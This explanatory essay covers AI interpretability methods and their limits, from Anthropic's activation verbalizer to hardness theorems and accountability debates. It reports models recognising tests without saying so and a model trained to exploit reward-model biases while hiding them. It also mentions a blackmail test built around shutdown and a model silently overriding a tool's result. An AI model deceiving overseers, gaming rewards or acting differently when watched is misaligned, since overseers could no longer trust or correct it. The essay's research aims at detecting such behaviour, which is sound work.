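Training fails without a preliminary stage, because a language model given an inner activation in place of a word writes nonsense. The researchers therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read text snippets and describe what a language model "must be 'thinking about'" where each one broke off. They first trained the verbalizer and reconstructor on those descriptions, which typically brought the score to between 0.3 and 0.4.

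The verbalizer's text can help explain strange behavior. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one conversation it switched to Russian after the user mentioned vodka, but the vodka didn't seem to be the cause. The verbalizer's descriptions referred to Russian before the word appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "vodka" to "champagne". They suspected that somebody had translated prompts in the training data into English and left the replies in the original language, and they later found such data. OpenAI also traced its goblins to training, without reading activations, but Fraser-Taliente's team started with far fewer clues.

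In another case, the researchers gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculation tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The verbalizer's text suggested that the model had worked out the answer before using the tool and then relied on its own result. An attribution graph supported this explanation, because a feature for numbers ending in 91, active from the moment the model read the question, outweighed one for the tool's 92. The two methods have very different weaknesses, so their agreement is more convincing than either result alone.

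The researchers also tested whether they could change behavior by editing a description. Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the verbalizer's text at the line break mentioned a rabbit. They rewrote the text to be about a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activation. This worked about half the time, producing rhymes on "mouse" or "house", though some of the lines were odd.

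### Tests that models recognize, and motives they hide

Anthropic mainly wants to use the method to find things a model represents but doesn't write down. One is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the verbalizer's text showed signs of this awareness in 16% of tests for destructive actions during coding, although Claude never mentioned a test. The figure was 26% on problems from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and under 1% in real conversations on claude.ai.

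The researchers took 50 random points from each transcript and counted the transcript as aware if the text for any one of them referred to testing, so these percentages don't measure how strongly the model suspected a test. Under that rule, a false-positive rate of one in 1,000 per point would by itself flag about 5% of transcripts. But the researchers applied the same rule to real conversations, so it can't explain the gap between 26% and under 1%.

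As a further check, the researchers had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more like real requests, and the measured awareness fell or stayed level on all of them. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a verbalizer guessing from test-like material would also mention tests less often when the material looked more natural. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reply that the verbalizer receives only one activation, not the conversation, so it has little to base such a guess on. The tool can also miss awareness. On a test that gives Claude the chance to blackmail an engineer who plans to shut it down, the tool detected less awareness than Claude expressed in its own writing.

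The method's ability to uncover hidden motives is easier to assess, because Anthropic tested it on a model that had been trained to have one. Its researchers first trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on documents about an invented Oxford study. The study listed 52 supposed biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. One supposed bias was giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate. The researchers then trained the model to exploit 47 of these biases and hide that it was doing so. AI agents audited the model, and an audit succeeded if the agent found the single motive behind the model's odd behaviors.

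Without access to the training data, agents with a natural language autoencoder succeeded 12–15% of the time, compared with under 3% for agents without the autoencoder, even when they had other interpretability tools. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help, because they had features for particular habits, such as adding chocolate, but none for the idea that connected them. The improvement is large, but 85–88% of audits still failed on a flaw that Anthropic had planted. The result also depended on which layer the autoencoder was trained on. Explanations from a later layer mentioned particular biases but never reward models. When agents could search the documents from the model's initial training, which included the fake study, they did well without the autoencoder.

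### Why a good reconstruction can come from a false explanation

The verbalizer often invents details. Its text for the rabbit couplet quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt, and its text for a passage on Korean historical records named a source that the passage didn't mention. Errors like these are easy to catch by checking the original text, but claims about what the model was thinking are harder to check this way, and the training gives only weak protection against false ones.

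The reason is that the reconstruction score applies to the whole description. Suppose the verbalizer writes that a passage concerns Korean royal records and cites a particular chronicle. The first claim alone may place the reconstructed activation close to the original. Citing the wrong chronicle from the right dynasty lowers the score little and may even raise it, since it points in roughly the right direction. Similarly, a description of the blackmail test could get most of its score from an accurate account of the scenario, even if the added remark that the model suspects a trick is false.

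Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this by deleting claims one at a time. Removing true claims damaged the reconstruction more than removing false ones, but the difference was too noisy to identify which individual claims were true. False claims remained about as common at the end of training as at the beginning. Broad themes were more accurate than details, and claims that recurred across neighboring words were more often true. The researchers therefore focus on themes and look for confirmation elsewhere.

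Good reconstruction could hide other problems too. The verbalizer and reconstructor might develop a private code that carries information people can't read. The researchers tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their order and translating them into French. The score fell only slightly, which suggests that it depends mostly on the descriptions' ordinary meaning. A score of 0.7 also leaves 30% of the variance unexplained, and the missing part could be important. Some information may be impossible to put into words, such as the trigger for a hidden behavior trained into a model. And the initial training used Opus 4.5's guesses about what a model would be thinking, which may have taught the verbalizer to produce plausible thoughts.

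*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a given statement. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept this and call the verbalizer a black box. The verbalizer describes what one activation encodes, but not how the model computed it. In that respect its output is closer to a reason explanation than to a mechanism, and using it means relying on one model to report on another.

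The verbalizer also requires a lot of computation. It writes about 500 tokens (words or parts of words) for every activation, so reading a 10,000-token transcript in full would produce about five million tokens of commentary. The researchers consider a transcript of that length roughly the practical limit, and agents often produce much longer ones. The Jacobian lens, which needs less computation, estimates how small changes at an inner layer would on average affect the model's later output, and uses this to list words that the layer represents. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that more reliably finds the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. It needs only one fixed calculation per layer, but it produces words rather than sentences.

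### Two leading teams change their aims

Researchers disagree about whether tools like these amount to success. The original ambition was to reverse-engineer a network, as a programmer might recover readable source code from a compiled program. In March 2025 the interpretability team at Google DeepMind reported that sparse autoencoders, one route to that goal, did worse than simple linear classifiers at detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, especially on kinds of prompt that were not in the training examples. The team then gave research on sparse autoencoders lower priority.

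*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, December 2025) announced that the DeepMind team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving practical safety problems and measuring its progress on them. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, gave an example in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. Anthropic had worried that Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved well in safety tests partly because it recognized them. Its researchers suppressed the internal signs of that recognition and checked whether the behavior got worse, which didn't require a complete account of the model. Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for the 80,000 Hours podcast, reports that Nanda considers the field's most ambitious vision "probably dead" because he sees no path to understanding deeply and reliably what AIs are thinking.

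Anthropic's team made a similar change a year later. Lindsey writes that the team had focused mainly on a long-term effort to understand networks fully, and that it now favors work likely to help with safety within 6 to 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. Lindsey writes that the team also changed focus because models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, so monitors that read only text may catch less, and because developers need to find out why their models have misbehaved.

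Some critics think researchers who have turned to practical goals are giving up too early. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues that nobody could have predicted how Newton's or Darwin's theories would be useful, especially before the theories existed. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* adds that practical tests favor whatever already competes well with easy methods that ignore a model's internals, whether or not it produces understanding. This objection is fair but hard to act on, because it gives a team with limited time no way to tell whether its research is succeeding slowly or failing.

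Neither change of priorities refutes Amodei's forecast. A hospital MRI can find a tumor without explaining how the brain works, and the checkup he describes would likewise only need to detect problems. The changes do count against the stronger hope that developers will soon be able to trace every step behind anything a model does.

### Goodfire's argument that neurons are already legible

In October 2026, Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had given up on fully understanding neural networks because of a mistake. He contends that superposition was the wrong explanation for neurons that seem to do several unrelated jobs. If he is right, researchers can study neurons directly, without using sparse autoencoders to untangle them.

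Cammarata now rejects evidence for superposition that he helped produce. In 2019, he and Chris Olah found a circuit in the image model InceptionV1 in which a car feature appeared to spread into unrelated dog neurons, which they took as a case of superposition. Superposition would require a later part of the network to recover the car feature from those neurons, and he now says that none does. Almost none of the neurons in the model's last layer had seemed interpretable. He reports that 99–100% of them are after improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data.

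He proposes instead that a neuron starts by detecting one thing and comes to detect related things too. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy" and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages would think the neuron mixed unrelated things.

Cammarata divides each neuron in a language model into two "poles", one for positive activity and one for negative. In the open model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure, but the models, tools and standards have all changed since then. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on what counts as "one thing".

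In a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran more exact tests. They set the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero in another Qwen model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote short descriptions of what each neuron does. Using these descriptions, a judge model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would be active in a passage. This test used random text for comparison, which is easier than distinguishing between closely related passages. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons have unrelated roles.

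Because the 92.2% figure came from a single model, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models, measuring how many neurons each needed per token to keep the rise in error within the same 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. The direction of that change fits Goodfire's picture, but even the lowest share is far above the 7.8% in the Qwen model. The number of neurons needed also rose about twentyfold, so a larger model may use a smaller share of its neurons and still give a reader more to follow.

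Another critic, testingthewaters (2026), praises the work in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* but argues that such results depend on the prompts studied. People want interpretability partly to predict what a model will do in situations nobody has tried, where a description that fits a neuron on ordinary text may fail. The critic also notes that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the findings hold for their unpublished architectures. Cammarata reports similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3, but this doesn't answer the point because Kimi K3 is an open model.

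Independent support came from Anthropic's fellowship program. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in a Llama model was active for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospel writer John, because it promotes the name "John" in both cases. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, so a fact can be spread widely even if each neuron involved is readable.

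Their second post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested whether this legibility is useful. Neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviors in altered models, and steering a model with them worked about as well as using trained methods. They detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples. DeepMind had a similar result with sparse autoencoders, which were more readable than the alternative but worse at detection.

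Even if Goodfire is right about single neurons, the amount of reading remains a problem. In a model with a million neurons, 2–4% of the poles would be 40,000 to 80,000 poles that nobody yet understands. The Qwen model in the companion paper kept 320 neurons per layer for each token, in addition to a shared group that the test left alone. A model with 40 such layers would have 12,800 of these active neurons per token, and an agent may write many thousands of tokens in one task. Goodfire's answer is to have AI agents run the experiments and write the descriptions, so the explanation is only as trustworthy as the agents and the tests of their work.

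## The case that full inspection is impossible in principle

Amodei's forecast and Goodfire's percentages both depend on the assumption that a neural network becomes readable with enough work. Other writers think part of it will stay unreadable however good the tools become, for several reasons that people often conflate. A full explanation might be too long for anyone to understand, or finding it might take too much computation. Several incompatible explanations might fit the same network. An explanation short enough to use might guarantee very little. These arguments have different weaknesses, so a good reply to one may not answer the others.

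### Explanations too long to understand

In 2009 the philosopher Paul Humphreys, writing about computer simulations, defined essential epistemic opacity. Roughly, a process is essentially opaque to someone who, by nature, cannot know all the steps that matter for judging its results. Language models seem to meet this definition, since a model with 100 billion weights may do about 100 billion multiplications to produce one token, and a person checking one multiplication a second would need more than 3,000 years. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy similarly argues that for some decisions made by advanced AI, no explanation can be both fully accurate and comprehensible to people.

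Hendrycks and Hiscott give a more concrete version in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while people want an explanation of about a paragraph, which is less than a kilobyte and so at least a billion times smaller. They reason that if so short a text could capture the model's behavior, engineers could probably make the model itself far smaller. A summary that keeps only the main patterns also loses the edge cases, where no simple rule gives the right answer and where risks often arise.

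*Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) describes a "Complexity Gap Theorem", by which any explanation significantly simpler than the model must fail on some inputs. A small example shows why to expect this. Suppose a system answers yes or no to 16 questions. There are 2¹⁶, or 65,536, possible sets of answers, but only 2⁸, or 256, possible 8-bit explanations. At least 65,280 of the sets therefore have no 8-bit explanation that gets every answer right.

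The theorem doesn't show how many inputs an explanation gets wrong or whether those errors matter. File size is also a poor guide to complexity, because a terabyte of weights may contain a lot of redundancy. Mathematicians usually measure complexity by the length of the shortest program that gives the same outputs. *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* goes further and claims that the valuable part of a model is exactly the part nobody can explain. But it also accepts that partial explanations are useful, because they can narrow the most dangerous blind spots.

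Most people who ask about a model don't need an explanation of everything it does. Explaining how Claude added 36 and 59 takes a few sentences, and the explanation doesn't need to cover how Claude writes poetry. A terabyte of weights makes a complete explanation implausible, but it is a weak argument against explaining one kind of act.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also accept looking inside models, but they recommend starting from patterns of activity across many neurons. They compare AI to the weather, which meteorologists forecast without tracing every molecule. Researchers can, for example, find a pattern for honesty and strengthen it. Williams and colleagues reply that interpretability researchers are not committed to studying only the smallest parts, because a mechanism can exist at any level. The two groups therefore disagree mostly about which level to study.

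The disappointing results that critics cite are harder to answer. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months studying a group of components that seemed to carry out one task in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. When they slightly changed the task's format, those components explained less of the model's performance. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) finds similar limits in newer work. An analysis can identify a real step in the computation and still miss others that contribute to the same behavior. Most methods for finding circuits also explain only a single token, while an agent's decision to delete a file may develop over thousands. These results are evidence about present methods, and showing that no method could succeed requires a different kind of argument.

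### Rice's theorem and finite networks

People sometimes cite Rice's theorem, which dates from the 1950s, as proof that full inspection is impossible. The theorem concerns properties of what programs compute, such as whether a program ever prints a certain word. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no single procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property. The difficulty is that programs can run forever, so an inspector who has waited a year for the word can't tell, in general, whether it will ever appear.

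Rice's theorem does not directly apply to a trained network, which has a fixed number of weights, takes inputs up to a fixed length and finishes each pass in a fixed number of steps. One could in principle settle any question about its outputs by trying every input. The theorem might apply to agents that write and run their own programs with unlimited storage. Even then, it would rule out only a procedure that works for all such agents, and someone might still prove what they wanted to know about a particular one. The theorem also doesn't cover the steps by which a program gets its result, and people usually mean examining those steps when they talk about looking inside.

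Trying every input is impossible in practice, because a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10⁴⁷ possible prompts that are only ten tokens long. For a finite network, then, the question is how much work inspection must take.

### The cost of proving what a network will do

In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) studied how much computation this takes for networks made of ReLUs, a very common type of unit that passes on positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Verifying a property of such a network means proving that the property holds for every input in some range.

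For any given input, each ReLU is either on or off. Once we fix which ones are on, the rest is simple linear arithmetic and the property is easy to check. Take a network with one input *x* and two ReLUs, whose output is

max(0, *x*) − max(0, −*x*)

If *x* is between 0 and 1, the output can't be greater than 1. This is easy to prove by checking the four combinations of on and off for the two ReLUs. With the first on and the second off, the output equals *x*, which is at most 1. Within this range, the other three combinations are possible only when *x* is exactly 0, and then the output is 0. With *n* ReLUs there can be 2ⁿ combinations, which is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 ReLUs.

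Katz and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-complete. A computer can quickly confirm that a proposed input violates the property, but nobody knows a method that finds such an input quickly for every network, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

This result is about the worst case, and the same paper shows that actual cases can be easier. The researchers verified several properties of 45 networks with 300 ReLUs each, early prototypes for a system that helps unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. They proved, for instance, that the networks always report no conflict when the other aircraft is far enough away. Their algorithm delays splitting the problem into cases where a ReLU is on or off, and for many ReLUs it never needed to split. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) also notes that the method often works without any splitting.

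In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) write that verifiers do not yet scale to a full language model, so they worked on one layer at a time. They examined how far a sparse autoencoder, or a similar readable stand-in, could depart from the real layer when words in a sentence are replaced with synonyms. In GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, they found a substantial gap at every layer and a larger one in later layers. The verifier gives only an upper limit, which might be higher than the true gap, but a direct search for bad cases also found larger gaps in the later layers.

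Ladner and Althoff then retrained one stand-in to make it easier to verify, and the largest gap they could not rule out fell by about 90%. But after a change of wording, only two or three of its 20 most active features were guaranteed to remain among the most active. Some of this instability probably comes from GPT-2 itself, whose next-token prediction changed in 21% of cases when they replaced a single word with a synonym.

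### The cost of finding a circuit

A verified property describes what a network does. The search for how it does it has its own hardness results, from Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*. They define a circuit as a subset of a network's neurons. A circuit is sufficient for some behavior if it gives the same output as the whole network when it runs alone. Each neuron is either in the subset or out of it, so *n* neurons give 2ⁿ candidates:

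| Neurons | Candidate circuits | Time to try them all at a billion per second |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | about 1 million | 1 millisecond |
| 60 | about 10¹⁸ | 37 years |
| 100 | about 10³⁰ | 40 trillion years |
| 300 | about 10⁹⁰ | about 10⁷⁴ years |

There is probably no fast way to search these candidates that works for every network. Adolfi and colleagues proved that deciding whether a network has a sufficient circuit below a given size is NP-complete, even if the circuit only has to match the network on one input. If it has to match on every input, the problem belongs to a class that computer scientists believe is harder still. The problem is no easier for networks with few layers. Accepting a circuit that is only close to the smallest doesn't help either, because the researchers ruled out efficient approximation in all five senses they considered. Their proofs cover multilayer perceptrons,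 a simple type of network that also forms part of the transformers behind language models.

Some less ambitious searches are fast. One finds the neurons that respond strongly to one set of inputs and weakly to another. Another finds a sufficient circuit along with a single neuron that it can't do without. This second search puts the neurons in any order and removes the first half. If the remaining neurons still give the right output, it removes more, and if not, it puts some back. Each test halves the range in which the essential neuron could lie, so a million neurons need only about 20 tests. But the resulting circuit may contain many neurons that contribute nothing.

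Adolfi and colleagues suspect that popular automated methods, which remove components one by one when the effect is small, solve this easier problem. That would explain why the circuits these methods find often include unnecessary parts or fail on new inputs. Trained networks might have some structure that makes the hard searches easy, but the researchers think the evidence so far is against it. This weakens the reply that worst cases are not typical. The aircraft networks show that the reply can hold for verification, but not that it holds for circuits.

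Another hope is that AI will do the searching. It would have to find shortcuts, because speed alone would help very little. A computer a thousand times faster could exhaustively search a network with only about ten more neurons. But AI has become good at difficult searches. Beisbart recounts that OpenAI announced in 2026 that a system of 10,000 AI agents had solved a famous problem about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, though disputes about the discovery remain. If an AI system found a circuit for one input, nobody would need to trust the system, because anyone could run the circuit and compare its output with the network's. A circuit meant to work for all inputs is much harder to check and would need a proof.

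Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, show how to get such proofs for a limited range of inputs. They join a network and its circuit into one larger network, give both halves the same input, and have a verifier prove that the two outputs never differ by more than a set amount. They did this for vision models that are standard in verification research. Circuits found by the usual method of testing sample inputs stopped matching the network after extremely small changes to an image, while the new circuits were guaranteed to keep matching it. The guarantee does not show that a circuit is the smallest one that matches the network, or the only one.

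### One network, several explanations

Hadad and colleagues use a toy network to illustrate different meanings of "minimal", and it also shows how explanations multiply. The network has two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, which are each 0 or 1, and six components:

- *v*₁ copies *x*₂.
- *v*₂ and *v*₃ each copy *x*₁.
- *v*₄ and *v*₅ are each 1 if the two inputs differ and 0 if they are the same.
- *v*₆ is always 0.

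The network outputs 1 if an odd number of components are 1, and 0 otherwise. Since *v*₂ always equals *v*₃ and *v*₄ always equals *v*₅, each pair cancels out, and the output is always *x*₂.

Of the 64 subsets of the components, 16 give the right output for every input. Eleven of these contain a smaller subset that also works, and five do not. One of the five is *v*₁ alone, and the other four combine either *v*₂ or *v*₃ with either *v*₄ or *v*₅. The explanation based on *v*₁ is that the network copies its second input. The explanation based on each of the other four is that the network reads the first input, computes whether the second differs from it, and derives the second from that. All five explanations predict every output correctly.

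A preference for the smallest circuit would select *v*₁, but only because it is short. In an experiment on the whole network, however, removing any one of the first five components makes the output wrong for some inputs. So *v*₁ is enough by itself, but the intact network also relies on other components. A list of all six components and how they combine doesn't have this ambiguity, because the competing explanations appear only when someone tries to shorten the list.

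Larger networks have the same problem. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) reports that Méloux and colleagues had already shown that many different algorithms can match a single neural network. Sutter's team then asked what counts as a match, and tested this on a task for which interpretability researchers have a well-known explanation. In this task, a sentence introduces Juana and Kristi, then says that Kristi gives something to someone, and the model should predict "Juana". *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes the circuit researchers found for this task, with parts that detect the repeated name, suppress it and move the other name to the output. It counts this circuit among the best evidence that networks are not arbitrary black boxes.

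To test whether a model uses a particular algorithm, researchers replace an intermediate value, such as which name the sentence repeats, with the one from another sentence and see whether the answer changes as the algorithm predicts. Lindsey and colleagues ran a similar test when they replaced Texas with California. The value may be spread over many neurons, so researchers first train a map that translates the model's activations into the algorithm's variables.

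Sutter and colleagues proved that if this map can be arbitrarily complex, any algorithm for a task will match any network that performs the task, under fairly mild conditions. The main ones are that every layer keeps all the information about the input and can lead to every possible output. A powerful enough map can then recover the input from the activations, run the algorithm itself, and write back whatever activations produce the desired answer, so the match doesn't show that the network runs the algorithm.

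This also happened in practice. With complicated maps, the algorithm for the names task matched untrained language models, which had random weights and couldn't do the task, in 100% of tests. The theorem only shows that a suitable map exists, perhaps one that memorizes its examples, but the experiment tested the maps on examples they had not seen in training.

When the researchers allowed only linear maps, which can do little more than rotate the activations, the match came close to perfect only for the fully trained model. This restriction makes the test informative again, although it does not prove that only one algorithm will pass. It also needs a justification, because there is good evidence that networks encode some information nonlinearly. Researchers who allow only linear maps may therefore miss real mechanisms, but allowing any map may lead them to find mechanisms that do not exist.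 Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to choose a point in between.

Williams and colleagues are less troubled by multiple explanations. Sparse autoencoders may split one feature into several, depending on the researcher's settings, and many people see this as a defect because they assume that a network has one true set of features. Williams and colleagues reject that assumption because they think the best description depends on the purpose. That is reasonable when the descriptions are compatible, but it would not satisfy an investigator who has to find out whether an agent deleted a file to save space or to hide a mistake. The investigator needs an experiment whose result depends on which explanation is right. In the toy network, removing *v*₂ would be enough to refute the claim that *v*₁ did everything.

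### Shorter proofs and weaker guarantees

Even a correct explanation may not support a strong guarantee. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, using models small enough to understand well. They trained 151 tiny transformers to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The models learned to give larger numbers more attention, by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up, and to copy the number with the most attention. On average they were right 99.92% of the time.

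The researchers then wrote computer-assisted proofs that a model's accuracy could not be below a certain level. The longest proof runs the model on all 64⁴ sequences, or about 16.8 million. Shorter ones use the explanation to avoid most of that work:

| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Analyze the model's three main pathways separately | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
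| Use more of the explanation | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, without one insight | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The guarantee weakens because a proof has to assume the worst case for anything it doesn't describe. The insight in the last row avoids combining worst cases that can't occur together. Suppose a model's margin of safety is the sum of two parts. For some inputs the parts are 0 and 10, and for the rest they are 10 and 0, so the margin is always 10. A proof that takes the lowest value of each part separately gets 0 + 0, which guarantees nothing, while a proof that considers each group of inputs separately gets the full 10. In the experiment, this kind of method doubled the guaranteed accuracy with about the same amount of computation.

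So a better explanation can strengthen a short proof, but Gross and colleagues doubt that this will always be possible. Parts of a network look like noise. If 100 small errors of size 1 have random signs, they typically add up to about 10, but a proof must allow for 100 unless it can show that they cancel. This allowance can grow quickly as errors pass through a network, until the guarantee is worthless. The researchers speculate that there is often no short explanation of why the errors stay small. They found this difficulty in single-layer models, and the models people use every day have dozens of layers.

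They suggest that future work might settle for estimates of what typically happens. Such estimates would help an engineer who wants to know how often a model fails by accident. They would be less useful against someone who builds in a failure on purpose, because cryptography can hide properties from every efficient test.

### What the theorems rule out

The proven results are narrower than the claim that nobody can see inside these systems. They exclude three things:

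- an explanation much simpler than the model that is right about every input;
- a method that is fast for every network and either verifies any property one chooses or finds the smallest sufficient circuit, unless NP-complete problems turn out to be easy;
- the inference that a network uses an algorithm because some unrestricted map makes the two match.

The compact proofs are experimental results on small models. They don't rule out guarantees for large models, but they give a reason to expect that such guarantees will be hard to produce.

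These theorems also depend on how they define an explanation. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) points out that interpretability researchers do not yet share a formal definition of a "mechanistic description". A proof about subsets of neurons does not necessarily apply to explanations in terms of broad patterns of activity, which might be easier or harder to find.

Explaining why an agent deleted a particular file is much easier than explaining its behavior on every possible input, because the prompt and activations are fixed. Finding the smallest circuit that produced the deletion is still hard, but a larger one could be just as informative if it included the step that went wrong.

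## The case that accountability does not require seeing the mechanism

Someone deciding who should answer for a deleted file may not need to see a circuit at all. The company's records might show that an employee gave the agent permission to delete files and that nobody had first tested the agent on a copy of the files. Several philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists think that, in general, a forum needs good evidence about what a system does and a person or company that must answer for it. In their view, demanding the mechanism as well sets a standard that nobody applies to medicines or to people.

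### Drugs that worked before anyone knew how

The philosopher Alex John London compared AI with medicine in 2019. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieves pain. They have prescribed lithium to stabilize mood for half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain. The best evidence for such treatments comes from randomized trials, in which researchers randomly assign patients to the treatment or a comparison group and count the outcomes. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so a large enough difference in outcomes is evidence that the treatment caused it, even if researchers don't know how.

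London adds that plausible mechanisms have often misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing as much breast tissue as possible would keep cancer from returning, until trials showed the theory was false. About nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval. London therefore argues that a regulator who insists on understandable systems may be sacrificing patients' health for explanations of doubtful value. If an opaque system detects 95% of cancers and an understandable one detects 90%, choosing the understandable one means missing 50 more cancers in every 1,000.

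London does not apply this to every field. Structural engineers know the relevant causes well enough that an explanation of why a bridge will stand is good evidence that it will. In fields without such knowledge, London would restrict each AI system to the tasks for which it has passed tests, much as a drug's label lists the conditions the drug treats.

A case from pneumonia care shows how demanding those tests must be. Researchers trained models to predict which patients would die, and a neural network rated patients with asthma as safer than average. Asthmatic patients in the data did die less often, but only because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the scores to decide who could go home would have put these patients in danger. The researchers preferred a less accurate model that they could read and correct. London replies that the network had correctly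 predicted deaths under standard care, and that the error would have been to use it for a different purpose.

That is right, but ordinary testing would not have revealed the danger. More records from the same hospitals would have confirmed the pattern, because the asthmatic patients in those records had also received intensive care. Revealing the danger would have required a trial in which the scores affected treatment, and patients might have died. A doctor who could read the model would have noticed, before any trial, that it handled asthma oddly.

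### How much testing is enough

In 2018 the philosophers Juan Durán and Nico Formanek generalized the case for relying on tests. They accept Humphreys's claim that some computations are essentially opaque, but argue that people can still have good grounds to believe the results. Their view, computational reliabilism, adapts an older theory of knowledge in which a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. For example, people can trust their eyesight in good light without knowing how the retina works.

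For computer simulations, Durán and Formanek list four sources of evidence that a process is reliable:

- checks that the program solves its equations correctly and that its results match measurements;
- checks that the results survive reasonable changes in the assumptions;
- the record of earlier successes and failures;
- the judgment of experts.

Unlike most simulations, a neural network does not start from equations that scientists understand, so judging it depends much more on its record. How long that record must be depends on the failure rate to be ruled out. If a system fails at a rate *p*, the chance that it passes *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is about 5% when *p* is 3/*n*. So 3,000 tests without a failure give 95% confidence that the system fails less than once in 1,000 uses. The same confidence in a rate below one in a million would take about three million tests.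 A hospital network might have that many old scans, but nobody could easily run three million trials of an agent that works for hours on each task.

The calculation also assumes that the tests are a random sample of real use. In *How can we trust opaque systems?*, Schuster and Boge (2025) object that it is unclear how to judge whether there is enough test evidence and whether it is diverse enough. A tiny change to an image can make a network fail, and a network can pass a test by relying on an irrelevant clue, such as a mark that one hospital's scanner leaves on its images. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote gives this problem as one of two reasons why opacity matters in medicine. Opacity can keep people from ensuring that a model will work on new patients, and it can make it harder for clinicians and machines to decide well together.

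Drug trials also rely on the drug acting the same way inside a trial as outside it. The equivalent assumption is doubtful for some language models, since Anthropic used its tools to find signs that Claude recognized certain tests without mentioning it. Defenders can answer that investigators should measure behavior in real use. This worked with Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software recognized laboratory emissions tests and reduced pollution while they lasted. Researchers at West Virginia University measured the exhaust on ordinary roads and in 2014 reported nitrogen oxides at up to 35 times the US limit. They did not need to read the software to find the discrepancy, but by then the company had been selling such cars for about five years. Monitoring in real use is a reasonable safeguard when harm builds up gradually, but a poor one when a single act could be catastrophic.

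### People who misreport their reasons

The comparison with human decision-makers rests on evidence that people, too, often cannot say why they acted. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed this evidence in 1977 and added experiments of their own. In one, 52 shoppers examined four pairs of nylon stockings in a row and said which was best. The pairs were identical, but 40% of the shoppers chose the one on the far right and 12% chose the one on the far left. None gave position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it directly, nearly all denied that it had made any difference.

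In another experiment, students memorized pairs of words and then answered seemingly unrelated questions. Those who had learned "ocean–moon" were more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. Across eight such word associations, the pairs raised the frequency of the expected answer from 10% to 20%. The students gave other reasons, such as Tide being the best-known brand or their mothers using it. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their choices as an onlooker might, by drawing on common beliefs about why anyone would make them.

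The stockings experiment is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. The sample was small, and being last may have made a pair feel better to the touch. If so, a shopper who praised the knit accurately reported a late step in the decision and missed only the earlier effect of position.

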